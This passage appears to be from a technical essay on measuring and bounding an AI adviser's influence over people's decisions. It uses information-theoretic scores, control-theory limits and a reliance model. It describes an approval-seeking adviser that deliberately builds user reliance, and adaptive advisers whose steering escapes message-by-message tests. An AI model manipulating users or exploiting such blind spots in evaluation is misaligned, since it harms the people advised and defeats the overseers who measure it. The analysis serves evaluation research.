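A low score on a coarse partition does not limit the scores on finer ones, which are bounded only by the entropy of the message. In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard, valued task and an easy alternative, while the state of the task stays the same. An evaluator who tracked only that state would measure zero influence, even if the adviser controlled every choice.

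Adding variables does not solve this if the evaluator scores each one separately. Suppose the firm either deploys with an audit or delays without one after message 1, and either deploys without an audit or delays with one after message 2, with equal probability in each case. Deployment has a probability of 0.5 after both messages, and so does an audit, so both variables score zero. But the four outcomes scored together give 1 bit, the most that two messages can carry. The probability of an unaudited deployment is 0 after message 1 and 0.5 after message 2.

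MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe the same weakness in a related measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. They recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, since a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Similarly, a low influence score does not necessarily mean that an adviser has little influence.

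### Within-cell influence

An evaluator who has recorded the finer outcomes can calculate exactly how much a grouping leaves out. The chain rule for mutual information is

I(M;Y) = I(M;f(Y)) + I(M;Y|f(Y))

The last term is the average number of bits that the message tells about the exact outcome to someone who already knows the cell. It is the within-cell influence, which a score on the coarser partition misses. For the firm:

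- "Deployed or not" gives 0.278 = 0 + 0.278, so all of the influence is within cells.
- "Audited or not" gives 0.278 = 0.278 + 0, so none of it is.
- "Deployed without audit, or anything else" gives 0.278 = 0.091 + 0.187.

The 0.187 comes entirely from the "anything else" cell, because the other cell contains only one outcome. "Anything else" covers three outcomes and occurs 75% of the time. When it occurs, the message provides 0.249 bits of information about which of the three it was, and 0.75 × 0.249 = 0.187. About two-thirds of the adviser's influence therefore concerns distinctions that these customers don't care about, such as whether a delayed product gets an audit.

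Within-cell influence is not a fault in itself. If nobody cares about a distinction, the evaluator is right to leave it out, as with the position of the president's atoms. Other people can use the figure to see how much they might object to, and an evaluator can use it to test someone else's partition. But the figure depends on which finer partition the evaluator recorded. If the firm kept no record of audits, a report should give the within-cell influence for "deployed or not" as unknown, not as zero.

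Total variation distance has no exact equivalent. Merging three of the four outcomes lowers the distance from 0.6 to 0.3, but the distances within the cells, weighted by how common each cell is, need not add up to the 0.3 drop.

### The limit set by the number of cells

A partition with k cells can score at most log₂ k bits, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the cell, which is highest when all k cells are equally likely. The limit is 1 bit for a yes/no variable, 2 bits for four cells and 6 bits for 64. The score reaches the limit only if the message completely determines the cell and the cells are equally common overall. The number of messages also limits the score, and for the firm's adviser that limit is 1 bit on any partition.

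The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* has a ceiling of the same form, based on the number of options at each decision. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can be higher in a larger decision problem because there are more chances to see evidence of a goal.

If an evaluator divides each score by its own limit to make partitions comparable, a finer partition can score lower than a coarser one. The adviser reaches 28% of the limit for "audited or not" and 14% of the limit for all four outcomes. If the evaluator also recorded the result of an unrelated coin toss, there would be eight cells and the figure would fall to 9%, although the adviser had not changed. Dividing by the entropy of the message avoids this, because that entropy is the same for every partition. In the firm's case it is 1 bit, so the result is 28% with or without the coin.

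### Bits, probability points and value

A score in bits does not measure how much is at stake. Suppose an adviser raises a candidate's chance of winning an election from 50% to 75%, and the campaign uses it in half of such elections. The "message" is whether the adviser is on or off. Overall, the candidate wins 62.5% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.954 bits. The entropy is 1 bit with the adviser off and 0.811 bits with it on, an average of 0.906. The score is the difference, about 0.049 bits, which is less than 5% of the 1-bit limit for a yes/no variable, though most people would find that much influence over an election alarming.

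The score is small because mutual information grows roughly with the square of a change in probability. If the adviser raised the candidate's chance by only half as much, to 62.5%, the score would be about a quarter as large, at 0.011 bits.

The next table compares bits with two other ways of reporting the same influence. Suppose the candidate in the mayoral election would reopen a clinic worth £2 million to the town, and the winner of the school election gets £200 to spend on a party. The last adviser decides whether the campaign's leaflets are blue or green, which nobody cares about. Each adviser is on half the time.

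| What the adviser changes | Bits | Probability points | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral candidate's chance, from 50% to 75% | 0.049 | 25 | £500,000 |
| School candidate's chance, from 50% to 75% | 0.049 | 25 | £50 |
| Mayoral candidate's chance, from 0% to 25% | 0.138 | 25 | £500,000 |
| Chance of blue leaflets, from 0% to 100% | 1 | 100 | £0 |

Measured in bits, the adviser that picks the leaflets is about 20 times as influential as the one that makes the mayoral candidate a strong favourite. The hopeless candidate's gain is also nearly three times the front-runner's in bits, because outcomes near 0% or 100% are easier to predict and a change there is more informative. The two gains are equal in probability points, which readers can understand without training. But points don't reflect the difference between a town and a school, and they are awkward for a variable with many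 values, because the evaluator has to say which event they refer to.

Expected value is closest to what people care about. It changes by at most the total variation distance multiplied by the gap in value between the best and worst outcomes, an inequality that Oberman also uses. Suppose that an unaudited launch would cost customers £1 million on average and the other outcomes would cost them nothing. The distance for all four outcomes is 0.6, so sending message 1 instead of message 2 can raise their expected cost by at most £600,000. The actual increase is £300,000, because the probability of an unaudited launch rises by only 0.3. The upper limit holds even if all the evaluator knows about the outcomes is how good or bad they could be.

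Measuring value requires someone to supply prices, which the people affected may dispute. Gains and losses can also cancel out in a single total. If an adviser moves £1 million from tenants to landlords, the total stays the same, so an evaluator should report value separately for each group.

Value may even fall as information rises. In the model in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, this can happen when advice discourages people from making their own inquiries, although that discouragement cannot make final decisions worse when only two states of the world are possible. For most readers, an evaluator should probably report probability points for each stakeholder variable first, and give value where the prices are defensible. Bits are most useful for comparing partitions, because the chain rule makes them add up.

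### How often the adviser sends each message

Because mutual information compares each message with the adviser's usual mix, it can make a rare message look harmless. Suppose the firm's adviser serves many similar firms, and that message 1, which says that no outside check is necessary, becomes rarer:

| Share of firms that receive message 1 | Mutual information with "audited or not" | Total variation distance |
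|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.0012 | 0.6 |

Message 1 affects a firm that receives it as strongly in the last row as in the first. The average in the last row is tiny because almost no firm there receives message 1.

Harmful messages may well be rare in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that risked distorting users' view of reality, leading them to value judgements that were not really their own, or getting them to act against their values. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with substantially higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships. They measured the potential for harm, not what the users went on to do. One in a thousand would still be 1,500 conversations, and averaging over all 1.5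 million would make even a very large effect on those users look negligible.

#### Taking the maximum

Channel capacity removes the dependence on frequency by using whatever mix of messages gives the highest score:

C = max over p(m) of I(M;Y)

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows the difference between mutual information and capacity with an agent that has 100 possible actions, 99 of which lead to the same outcome. The other action leads to a different one. If the agent uses all 100 equally often, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, so its actions appear to hardly matter. The capacity is 1 bit, because the mix of actions that maximises mutual information uses the unusual action half the time. An adviser with 99 harmless replies and one that always changes the reader's decision would get the same two scores.

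Capacity can also measure the effect of an adviser that always sends the same persuasive message, if the evaluator counts "adviser off" as one of the possible messages.

Research on artificial agents uses capacity as a measure called empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising mix as a device for scoring the agent's situation. The mix does not forecast the agent's behaviour. Similarly, an adviser's capacity measures what it could do with its messages. An evaluator who wants to know what it does in practice needs the real frequencies of those messages.

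We still have to choose variables when we take the maximum. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count before calculating the capacity, and a partition does the same for an adviser. Merging cells cannot raise the score for any mix of messages, so it cannot raise the maximum, and the limit of log₂ k bits still applies.

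Capacity also doesn't measure stakes. For the election adviser, the best mix has it on 51% of the time, and the capacity is still about 0.049 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that empowerment measures what is possible, not how rewarding it is. Capacity measures how much information could be communicated through the outcomes, whether or not they matter to anyone. The firm's adviser has a capacity of 0.278 bits, so by choosing which message to send to each of 1,000 firms, it could in principle send nearly 278 bits, or about 35 characters, to someone who saw only which firms commissioned an audit.

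A more serious problem is that the maximum assumes people respond to a message the same way however often the adviser sends it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states in its definition that the channel is "kept fixed" during the maximisation. This is reasonable for a robot's motors, but people who hear "see a doctor today" every week will start to ignore it. They may also come to trust the adviser more. In Oberman's model, a message can make a person more reliant while recommending what they would have done anyway, so comparing that message with the baseline gives zero. In his example, an adviser that seeks approval can give up a little of it now for more reliance later. Its best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. A capacity estimated from short conversations may therefore be wrong for long ones.

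### Performative power

An evaluator can also maximise a change in people's behaviour instead of a number of bits. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this kind for competition authorities, who struggle to define markets for services such as video platforms. A firm's performative power is the largest average change that any one of its actions can cause across a population:

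P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population and F is the set of actions the firm can take. For each person u, z(u) is the recorded data as things stand, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which the firm may be able to approach but not reach. For an adviser, an action could be releasing a new version or changing the messages it sends.

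The choice of variables enters this definition in several places:

- *The population.* On a video platform, U could be the people who make videos or the people who watch them, and the firm may have much more power over one group than the other.
- *The recorded data.* For viewers, z(u) might be the time they spend on one genre, such as radical content. For creators, it might be the length and type of their videos. If z(u) leaves something out, the measure ignores any change in it.
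- *The distance.* To study the burden on creators, Hardt and colleagues suggest a distance based on what it costs to change a video. To study the effect on viewers, they suggest one that reflects harm to viewers. The same change in the same videos could be large by one distance and small by the other.
- *The actions.* Adding actions to F can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a short list may understate the firm's power.

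The effect of any single action gives a lower limit on performative power, which makes the measure practical. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier result on search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second position to the first gained 0.0048 clicks per display. If one person's clicks don't affect another's, the search engine's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048. The average advert in second position got 0.023 clicks per display, so the increase was 21%. Measured in bits, with each position used half the time, the effect would be about 0.0002.

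The result depends just as much on the population over which the effect is averaged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, sketch a calculation of Google's power over a price-comparison site. In online experiments, consistently moving the top search result down distorted its traffic by up to 66%. They lower this to 53% to cover the second result as well. They then suppose that 70% of the site's Google referrals arrive while it is in the top two results, and that 80% of its search referrals come from Google. Multiplying the three figures gives about 30% of the site's traffic. Similarly, if an adviser changes the chance of an audit by 60 percentage points among its users, and only 5% of firms use it, the average change across all firms could be as low as 3 points. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting one needs to specify the population.

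Performative power can detect some influence that a comparison of overall probabilities misses. Suppose half of all firms are 70% likely to deploy after message 1 and 30% likely after message 2, and the figures are reversed for the other half. The overall chance of deployment is 50% after either message, so mutual information and total variation distance are both zero. But each firm's chance differs by 40 percentage points between the two messages, and performative power averages the sizes of these differences, so they don't cancel out. The average individual difference is never smaller than the gap between the overall distributions.

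When measuring individual changes, chance alone could produce a large distance if z(u) records only whether a firm deployed. Two tosses of a fair coin differ half the time, so an action that changed no probabilities could appear to have an average effect of 0.5. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem in the advertising example by letting z(u) be each viewer's *probability* of clicking on each item. An evaluator of an adviser can also use probabilities, though estimating them for individual people or firms usually means using data from similar ones.

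An average over individuals can also understate what happens to the group. Suppose two candidates are level, and the forecast of their vote shares has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An adviser that makes every voter 1 point more likely to choose one of them has a performative power over votes of at least 0.01. By a normal approximation, it also raises that candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 75%. If people care about who wins, the evaluator should record the winner as well as the votes. The assumption that lets researchers add up effects on separate people is plausible for clicks on adverts, but it would probably fail here because voters talk to each other.

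Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a potential for harm, which can flag situations that deserve a closer look. They treat harm as separate, and say that inferring harm from power requires further argument about what the recorded changes mean to the people affected.

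## When a limit on control holds for the chosen variables

A test covers only the messages and readers that the evaluator included. A control bound, a proved upper limit on how far a controller can change or narrow outcomes, would also cover untested messages. But a bound proved for one set of variables can be false for another.

### The length of the message

Whichever variables are chosen, a message of n bits can carry at most n bits of information about what happens after someone reads it. The message has at most 2ⁿ possible versions, so its entropy is at most n bits, and its mutual information with any variable can't exceed its entropy. An adviser that can answer only "yes" or "no" therefore scores at most 1 bit, however capable it is, whether the variable is an election result, patients' health or the position of every atom in the sun.

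The evaluator has to count everything a reader could notice. An adviser that may also stay silent has three options, which can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. If it can also choose when to reply, it can convey more.

This limit is not very reassuring, because a few bits can settle most things people care about. An election between two evenly matched candidates has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a one-bit message is long enough to decide it. Thirty-three bits, about the length of four letters in ordinary computer text, can single out any person alive, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

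A few bits can also decide many things together. Suppose 1,000 towns each elect a mayor, every race is even, and all the voters follow a one-bit message that recommends either the incumbents or the challengers. The message then decides all 1,000 elections, but carries only 1 bit about the full set of results, because only two sets of results can occur. Under this limit, the adviser can still decide who wins in every town, but can't choose each town's winner separately.

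An evaluator needs a partition of the outcomes to find out what a given number of bits could do. If people's concerns divide the outcomes into k cells, log₂ k bits are enough to specify any one cell. Almost any written reply is longer than that, so the length limit rules out nothing for most stakeholder partitions.

Mutual information also becomes harder to interpret once the adviser knows something about the world. If a forecaster correctly says "rain" or "dry" every day, the forecasts may have nearly 1 bit of mutual information with the weather without changing it. For an informed adviser, a measure of how much the adviser narrows the range of outcomes can be more useful.

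### How much a controller can narrow outcomes

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit for any controller that observes a system and then acts on it:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

- *X* is the state of the system before the controller acts, and X′ is the state afterwards. *C* is the controller's action. For an adviser, the action is the message, and the reader is part of the system.
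- *ΔH_closed* is H(X) − H(X′), the number of bits of uncertainty that the informed controller removes.
- *ΔH_open* is the most that a blind controller could remove. A blind controller acts without regard to the state, like a hand brake. It can always do its best by repeating one action, because choosing at random never removes more.
- *I(X;C)* is the mutual information between the state and the action. It measures how much the controller's choice of action reflects what it has observed.

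Each bit of knowledge can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control could remove. In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the system is 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If both values are equally likely, a blind controller can't remove any uncertainty, because the values remain equally likely whether or not it flips them. A controller that sees the value can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. It has used 1 bit of knowledge to remove 1 bit of uncertainty. If it misreads the value 10% of the time, both figures fall to 0.53 bits. If the controller had a third action that set the system to 0 regardless of its value, it could remove the whole bit without any knowledge.

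Touchette and Lloyd later gave a second proof, which has four steps:

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes one particular action, c. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, because the controller chose c after seeing something. But the controller does the same thing on all of them, so it is acting blindly on that distribution and removes at most ΔH_open.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
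3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Together, these give H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C), which completes the proof.

The first step works only if ΔH_open is the best that blind control could do from any starting distribution, including ones the system never has. This can make the blind term very large.

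The theorem covers a single action. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that when a controller acts repeatedly, only new information reduces the entropy further. If a chatbot asks a patient the same question twice and gets the same answer, the second answer doesn't help the chatbot reduce the entropy any further.

#### Narrowing is only part of steering

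An adviser that turns a certain win for Alice into a certain win for Bob changes the outcome without reducing uncertainty, because the entropy is zero before and after. Turning a 75% chance for Alice into a 75% chance for Bob also leaves the entropy unchanged. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. A low limit on how much an adviser can reduce entropy therefore does not imply a low limit on its influence.

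The number of bits is also a poor guide to the size of the practical effect. Cao and Feito report calculations for a device that pushes microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. The upper limit on the extra flow the device can gain from information is proportional to the square root of the information, so cutting the information to a quarter only halves that limit. The limit on extra power is proportional to the information itself.

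### Why the theorem can fail for a grouped variable

The state X in the theorem contains everything that affects what happens next. An evaluator who has grouped the outcomes would like to replace X with the grouped variable, but the resulting statement may be false.

Suppose people care only about whether the firm launches each product. Let z be 1 if it launched its latest product and 0 if it did not. Let k be the manager's mood, which is 0 if the manager is cooperative and 1 if the manager is contrary. Both are as random as fair coins and independent of each other, and the mood changes at random from one product to the next. The adviser says either "don't launch" (c = 0) or "launch" (c = 1). A cooperative manager obeys and a contrary one does the opposite:

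| Manager's mood | After "don't launch" | After "launch" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (k = 0) | No launch | Launch |
| Contrary (k = 1) | Launch | No launch |

In symbols, the next z is k XOR c, which is 1 if exactly one of k and c is 1.

An adviser that can see the manager's mood, and wants no launches, sets c = k. It says "don't launch" to a cooperative manager and "launch" to a contrary one, and the firm never launches anything. The uncertainty about z falls from 1 bit to 0. With z in place of X, the terms on the right of the theorem would be:

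- *Knowledge: 0 bits.* The adviser's message depends only on the mood, which is unrelated to whether the firm launched its latest product.
- *Blind control: 0 bits.* An evaluator who ignores mood finds that the firm launches half the time after either message, so no fixed message makes the next decision more predictable.

The grouped version would therefore limit the adviser to removing 0 bits, when it actually removes 1. The original theorem still holds for the full state, which includes the mood. The entropy of z and k together falls from 2 bits to 1, because only the next mood remains uncertain. Blind control of the pair removes nothing, and the adviser knows 1 bit about the pair, so the limit is 1 bit, which is the amount the adviser removes.

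A test that compares this adviser's messages would also miss its influence. When the adviser chooses the messages, no launch follows either one, so the mutual information between message and outcome is zero. If the evaluator sends the messages at random instead, half of each kind lead to a launch, and the mutual information is still zero. The evaluator can detect the influence only by comparing the adviser's whole way of choosing messages with a baseline. If the firm would launch half its products without the adviser, the total variation distance between the outcome distributions with and without the adviser is 0.5.

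A result in Touchette and Lloyd's later paper suggests that this case isn't unusual. When every action removes the same amount of entropy, a controller makes full use of its knowledge only if the final state is statistically independent of its action. A thermostat that works perfectly keeps the room at the same temperature whether the heating is on or off, so a record of heating and temperature would show no connection between them. For an adviser that adapts to its readers, comparing outcomes with the whole system switched on and switched off is much more reliable than testing messages one by one.

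### The condition that repairs it

The theorem applies to a grouped variable if the variable's next value depends only on its present value and the action. If x is a detailed state and z is the cell that contains it, the condition is

p(next z | x, c) = p(next z | z, c) for every x in the cell

The next value of z may still involve chance, but once the present cell and the action are known, the hidden details must not change the probabilities. The grouped variable then behaves as a system in its own right, so the proof works with z in place of X. Knowing the hidden details doesn't help a controller steer z in that case. The launch variable fails the condition because the same message has opposite effects on managers in different moods.

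An evaluator can look for failures of the condition by checking whether, among recorded cases with the same present cell and the same message, anything else on record predicts the next cell. If mood predicts launches, for example, the condition fails. If nothing on record predicts the next cell, that is only weak evidence that the condition holds, because an unrecorded detail may matter.

I expect most stakeholder variables to fail. Whether a patient is well next month depends on her diagnosis, her age and how she responds to being told what to do, as well as on whether she is well today. Physical systems have the same problem. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the entropy of a grouped description usually rises over time even without outside noise, because details the grouping hid start to affect which cell the system is in.

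Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, handle this by separating the quantity people want to control from the full state. That quantity's next value depends on the full state and the action. They call a controller blind only if its actions share no information with the *full* state, so the adviser that reads the manager's mood would not count as blind.

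They applied this to reducing drag in a simulated fluid flowing between two walls. Describing the flow took 368,640 numbers. The controller measured how fast fluid near each wall was moving towards or away from it, and pushed or sucked fluid through the wall to oppose that motion. Drag fell by about 26%, although the controller never measured drag. To identify what information such a controller has, an evaluator has to look beyond drag, the variable that people care about.

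#### When the condition fails

An evaluator can add the hidden detail to the variable until the condition holds. For the firm, this means tracking the manager's mood along with the launches. The adviser's knowledge of the mood then counts as 1 bit, and the limit correctly becomes 1 bit. Each extra detail multiplies the number of cells, so the work grows quickly.

It also produces a limit for the larger variable, which need not hold for the smaller one. Suppose there are two coins on a table. The left one shows heads or tails at random, the right one always shows heads, and people care only about whichever coin is on the left. Swapping the coins removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the left-hand coin but none about the pair, because the uncertainty has moved to the right. An adviser that removes no uncertainty from a situation as a whole could therefore still remove all uncertainty about the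 part people care about. Ceilings on mutual information and total variation distance, by contrast, do carry over to coarser partitions. In the firm's case, the limit on the pair does apply to launches, but only because the next mood is always a fresh coin toss.

A second method gives a limit for the smaller variable directly. The evaluator keeps z but calculates the blind term from the full state, allowing every possible starting distribution. In one of these, the manager is certain to be cooperative. Always saying "don't launch" to that manager removes the whole bit, so the blind term is 1 and the limit is 1 + 0 = 1 bit. This method accounts for what the adviser might know about the hidden detail by assuming the blind controller already knows it. The proof works as before because whatever the adviser learns, it still faces one of those starting distributions. However, the limit may be too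 high to be useful.

### What a password can unlock

Learning one bit about its reader can add more than one bit to an adviser's capacity, which is the most information that its choice of message could carry about the outcome. A counterexample from an online discussion among AI alignment researchers shows this. Letting an adviser see very little therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays weak.

A sender transmits a message of a million bits together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. The receiver gets the message if the guess is right and only zeros if it is wrong. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, of guessing it, so the capacity is about a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password can transmit all million bits, so 50 bits of knowledge add a million bits of capacity.

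This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which is about removing uncertainty. A blind sender who always makes the same guess and sends the same message already produces zeros almost every time, so there is almost no uncertainty left to remove when the sender knows the password. Knowing it does let the sender choose the outcome.

To add uncertainty to the example, suppose the receiver starts with a million random bits and a wrong guess leaves them unchanged. A blind sender removes about a billionth of a bit of uncertainty on average, while a sender who knows the password can overwrite the random bits and remove all million. The theorem still holds, because its blind term allows any starting distribution, including one where the password is certain to be a particular string. Under that distribution, a blind sender who always entered that string would remove a million bits. The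 theorem's limit is therefore 1,000,050 bits, which is correct but not useful to an evaluator.

People can have something like passwords too. A manager may ignore all advice about launches unless it mentions a particular competitor, and an adviser that learned this might go from no influence to a great deal. If the evaluator records only whether the firm launches, the adviser's capacity cannot exceed 1 bit, whether or not it knows about the competitor. But an increase from almost 0 to 1 bit would take the adviser from almost no say in the launch to complete control of it.

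### A limit that reliance can outgrow

Oberman instead limits how much value a person can lose by taking advice. In his model, ε is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and the rest is what the person would have done anyway. Each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and each later round counts for γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9, all future rounds together can be worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

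Whatever the adviser says, a person who keeps to their own best plan whenever they aren't following advice loses at most

ε / (1 − γ)²

The adviser gets a chance to divert the person in every round, and a single diversion, such as signing a bad contract, may spoil everything that follows. Each of these contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Since the total value is itself at most 1/(1 − γ), the limit is informative only when ε is less than 1 − γ. The table shows what it permits when the person follows the advice 5% of the time:

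| γ | Most that all rounds can be worth | Limit is informative if ε is below | Largest possible loss at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 10% of the value |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | everything |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | everything |

In one of Oberman's examples, the limit is less than twice the loss. A person starts in a good situation worth 1 per round, and the adviser keeps trying to move them into a permanent bad one worth 0. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 5%, Oberman's formula gives a loss of 3.1 out of 10, compared with a limit of 5.

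Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, this limit covers changes that leave the uncertainty unchanged, such as replacing Alice with Bob. It also holds for any way of assigning values between 0 and 1 to the recorded states and actions, so people who disagree about what matters can use the same limit.

The evaluator still needs to estimate ε. Counting how often people do what the adviser recommends would overstate it, because some would have done the same anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients would see a doctor without advice, and 72 do after the chatbot tells them to. In Oberman's model, the chatbot changed the behaviour of 12 of the 40 who would otherwise have stayed at home, so ε is 30%.

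#### Why one check is not enough

An adviser's own messages can raise ε, so if a developer certifies the adviser as safe because ε was small at launch, the certification may not stay valid. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so they stop checking its directions, and after a year they follow it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone.

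In his model, reliance changes from one round to the next by the rule

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds it. The factor 1 − ε makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 100%.

In Oberman's smallest example, the person values the hard task at 1 and the easy alternative at 0, and would always choose the hard task if left alone. The adviser, which seeks approval, has two main messages, both recommending the easy alternative. One is as helpful as possible. The other gets 0.1 less approval but moves the person 1% of the remaining way to complete reliance, and a more reliant person gives more approval in every later round.

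At launch the person ignores the adviser, so ε is 0 and the certified limit on the loss is also 0. The next table uses Oberman's formulas to show what the adviser with the most approval would do if reliance never faded. A higher γ gives later approval more weight.

| γ | Rounds spent building reliance | Share of choices that follow the advice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
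| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

In this example, the share of each round's value that the person loses equals ε, so they could end up losing 90% of it to an adviser certified as harmless. Comparing each message's effect with the current ε would not help, because in this model no message's effect can exceed the current ε. Oberman proves that no limit calculated only from the starting ε can rule out an almost total loss. The calculation must also account for how much the future matters.

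#### One state and no measured influence

The task in this example has only one state, so an evaluator who measured influence on states alone would get 0 even at 100% reliance. If the evaluator also included the person's action, the total variation distance would be ε whenever the adviser recommends something the person would not have done. The single state meets the condition for applying Touchette and Lloyd's theorem to a grouped variable, since its next value doesn't depend on any hidden detail. The theorem would correctly limit the adviser to removing 0 bits of uncertainty about that state. A limit can be valid for a variable that leaves out everything people care about, so checking the condition cannot replace choosing the variables.

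#### Limits that the adviser cannot move

Oberman's limit still holds if something outside the conversation keeps ε low. For example, the firm could require its managers to decide 19 out of every 20 launches without consulting the adviser. If ε never exceeds 5%, the limit for 5% still applies to what the person can secure from their current position.

A cap does not undo earlier steering. In the example with the permanent bad situation, an adviser with ε capped at 5% still has a 92% chance of moving the person into it within 50 rounds. The cap also does nothing about skills that fade through disuse, and the model leaves out changes in what people want. As Oberman acknowledges, the people in the institution that enforces the cap may rely on the adviser too.

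## Whether a score built on human concerns is circular

Scores and control bounds depend on variables that an evaluator chose because people care about them. Some readers will object that this is circular, because the method takes in human judgement and presents it as a measurement. They may mean that the result is true by definition, that the method assumes a theory of human values, or that the adviser can change the concerns its score depends on.

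### Is the result true by definition?

If only listed variables count, the score can measure an adviser's influence only on things someone has already declared important. A critic might conclude that the score adds no information to the list.

Evaluators choose what to measure when they write the list, but the list doesn't determine the result. The firm's adviser scored 0 on deployment, but the same list would have given a total variation distance of 0.8 if the firm had deployed 90% of the time after message 1 and 10% after message 2. Results also varied in Google DeepMind's experiments, where researchers recorded similar actions in finance and health. The model got more people to invest but had no detectable effect on either health action.

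Liu and Zhang (2026) defend a similar position in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, on the broader question of whether grouping the parts of a system improves some property of its description. Different groupings lead to different answers. But once someone has fixed the grouping, the property and the rules for which groupings are allowed, the answer no longer depends on anyone's opinion.

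The critic is right that a change outside the list always scores zero, but this matters much more for low scores than for high ones. Merging cells can only hide influence, so an incomplete list is no reason to dismiss a distance of 0.6 on audits.

Some variables do make the result true by definition. "Whether the manager read a recommendation to hire an auditor" differs between the firm's two messages because it describes the messages, so it would score 1 even if the manager ignored both. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude such variables from their own measure. They can't list an AI's electricity consumption, since it directly reveals whether the AI is on, but they can list the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. "Whether the manager was manipulated into skipping the audit" is a less obvious case. Nobody can record it without looking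 at what the adviser wrote, so the evaluator should record whether the audit took place and judge the manipulation separately.

### Does the method assume a theory of human values?

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to measure impact partly to avoid defining human values. They describe the usual way to make a powerful AI safe as adding conditions to its goal, such as not killing anyone. These conditions must become more detailed as the AI becomes more capable, and someone may forget one. A general measure of impact would make the full list unnecessary. An evaluator who starts by asking people what they care about seems to give up that advantage.

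But naming a variable requires far fewer assumptions about what people want than ranking its values does. Alice's supporters and Bob's supporters disagree about who should win, but both can accept "who wins" as a variable. The firm's four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and the same four cells can be used for every ranking. Neither mutual information nor total variation distance changes if everyone's best outcome becomes their worst, because neither formula depends on which outcomes are good.

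The evaluator still needs to know which differences matter, and leaving a variable out amounts to treating it as worthless. Choosing which differences to count is therefore a judgement about values, though a weaker one than a full ranking of outcomes. It is harder to say whether the evaluator can avoid making that ranking too.

*Cut-offs* are the first difficulty. Suppose that without advice, half of a group of patients recover after 6 days and half after 20. With advice, the slower half recover after 12 days. If the variable is "recovered within a week", the recovery rate is 50% with or without advice, so the chatbot is measured as having no influence. If it is "recovered within two weeks", advice raises the rate from 50% to 100%. By choosing a cut-off, the evaluator decides whether those eight fewer days of illness matter, and for which patients. Recording the exact day of recovery avoids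 this choice but needs far more data.

The number of cells can also act as a hidden weight. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings, each giving a different brightness. If every setting is equally likely, the switch carries 1 bit about its bulb and the dial carries 8 bits about its own. If an evaluator records patients' pain on a 256-point scale and their survival as yes or no, pain can contribute up to 8 bits to the mutual information and survival at most 1. Pain can therefore count for more than survival even though nobody decided that it should.

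*Explicit weights* bring rankings back in full. Suppose a second adviser has a distance of 0.4 on deployment and 0 on audits, while the firm's adviser has 0 on deployment and 0.6 on audits. An evaluator who wants one number for each adviser has to weight the two variables:

| Weight on deployment | Weight on audits | Firm's adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
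| 90% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The weights alone determine which adviser looks more influential. The evaluator can avoid weights by publishing a separate score for each variable, but then often can't say which adviser has more influence overall. The reply to the critic therefore works for separate scores with defensible cut-offs but not for a single index, which always contains a ranking of concerns even if its designer never wrote one down.

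### What if the adviser changes what people care about?

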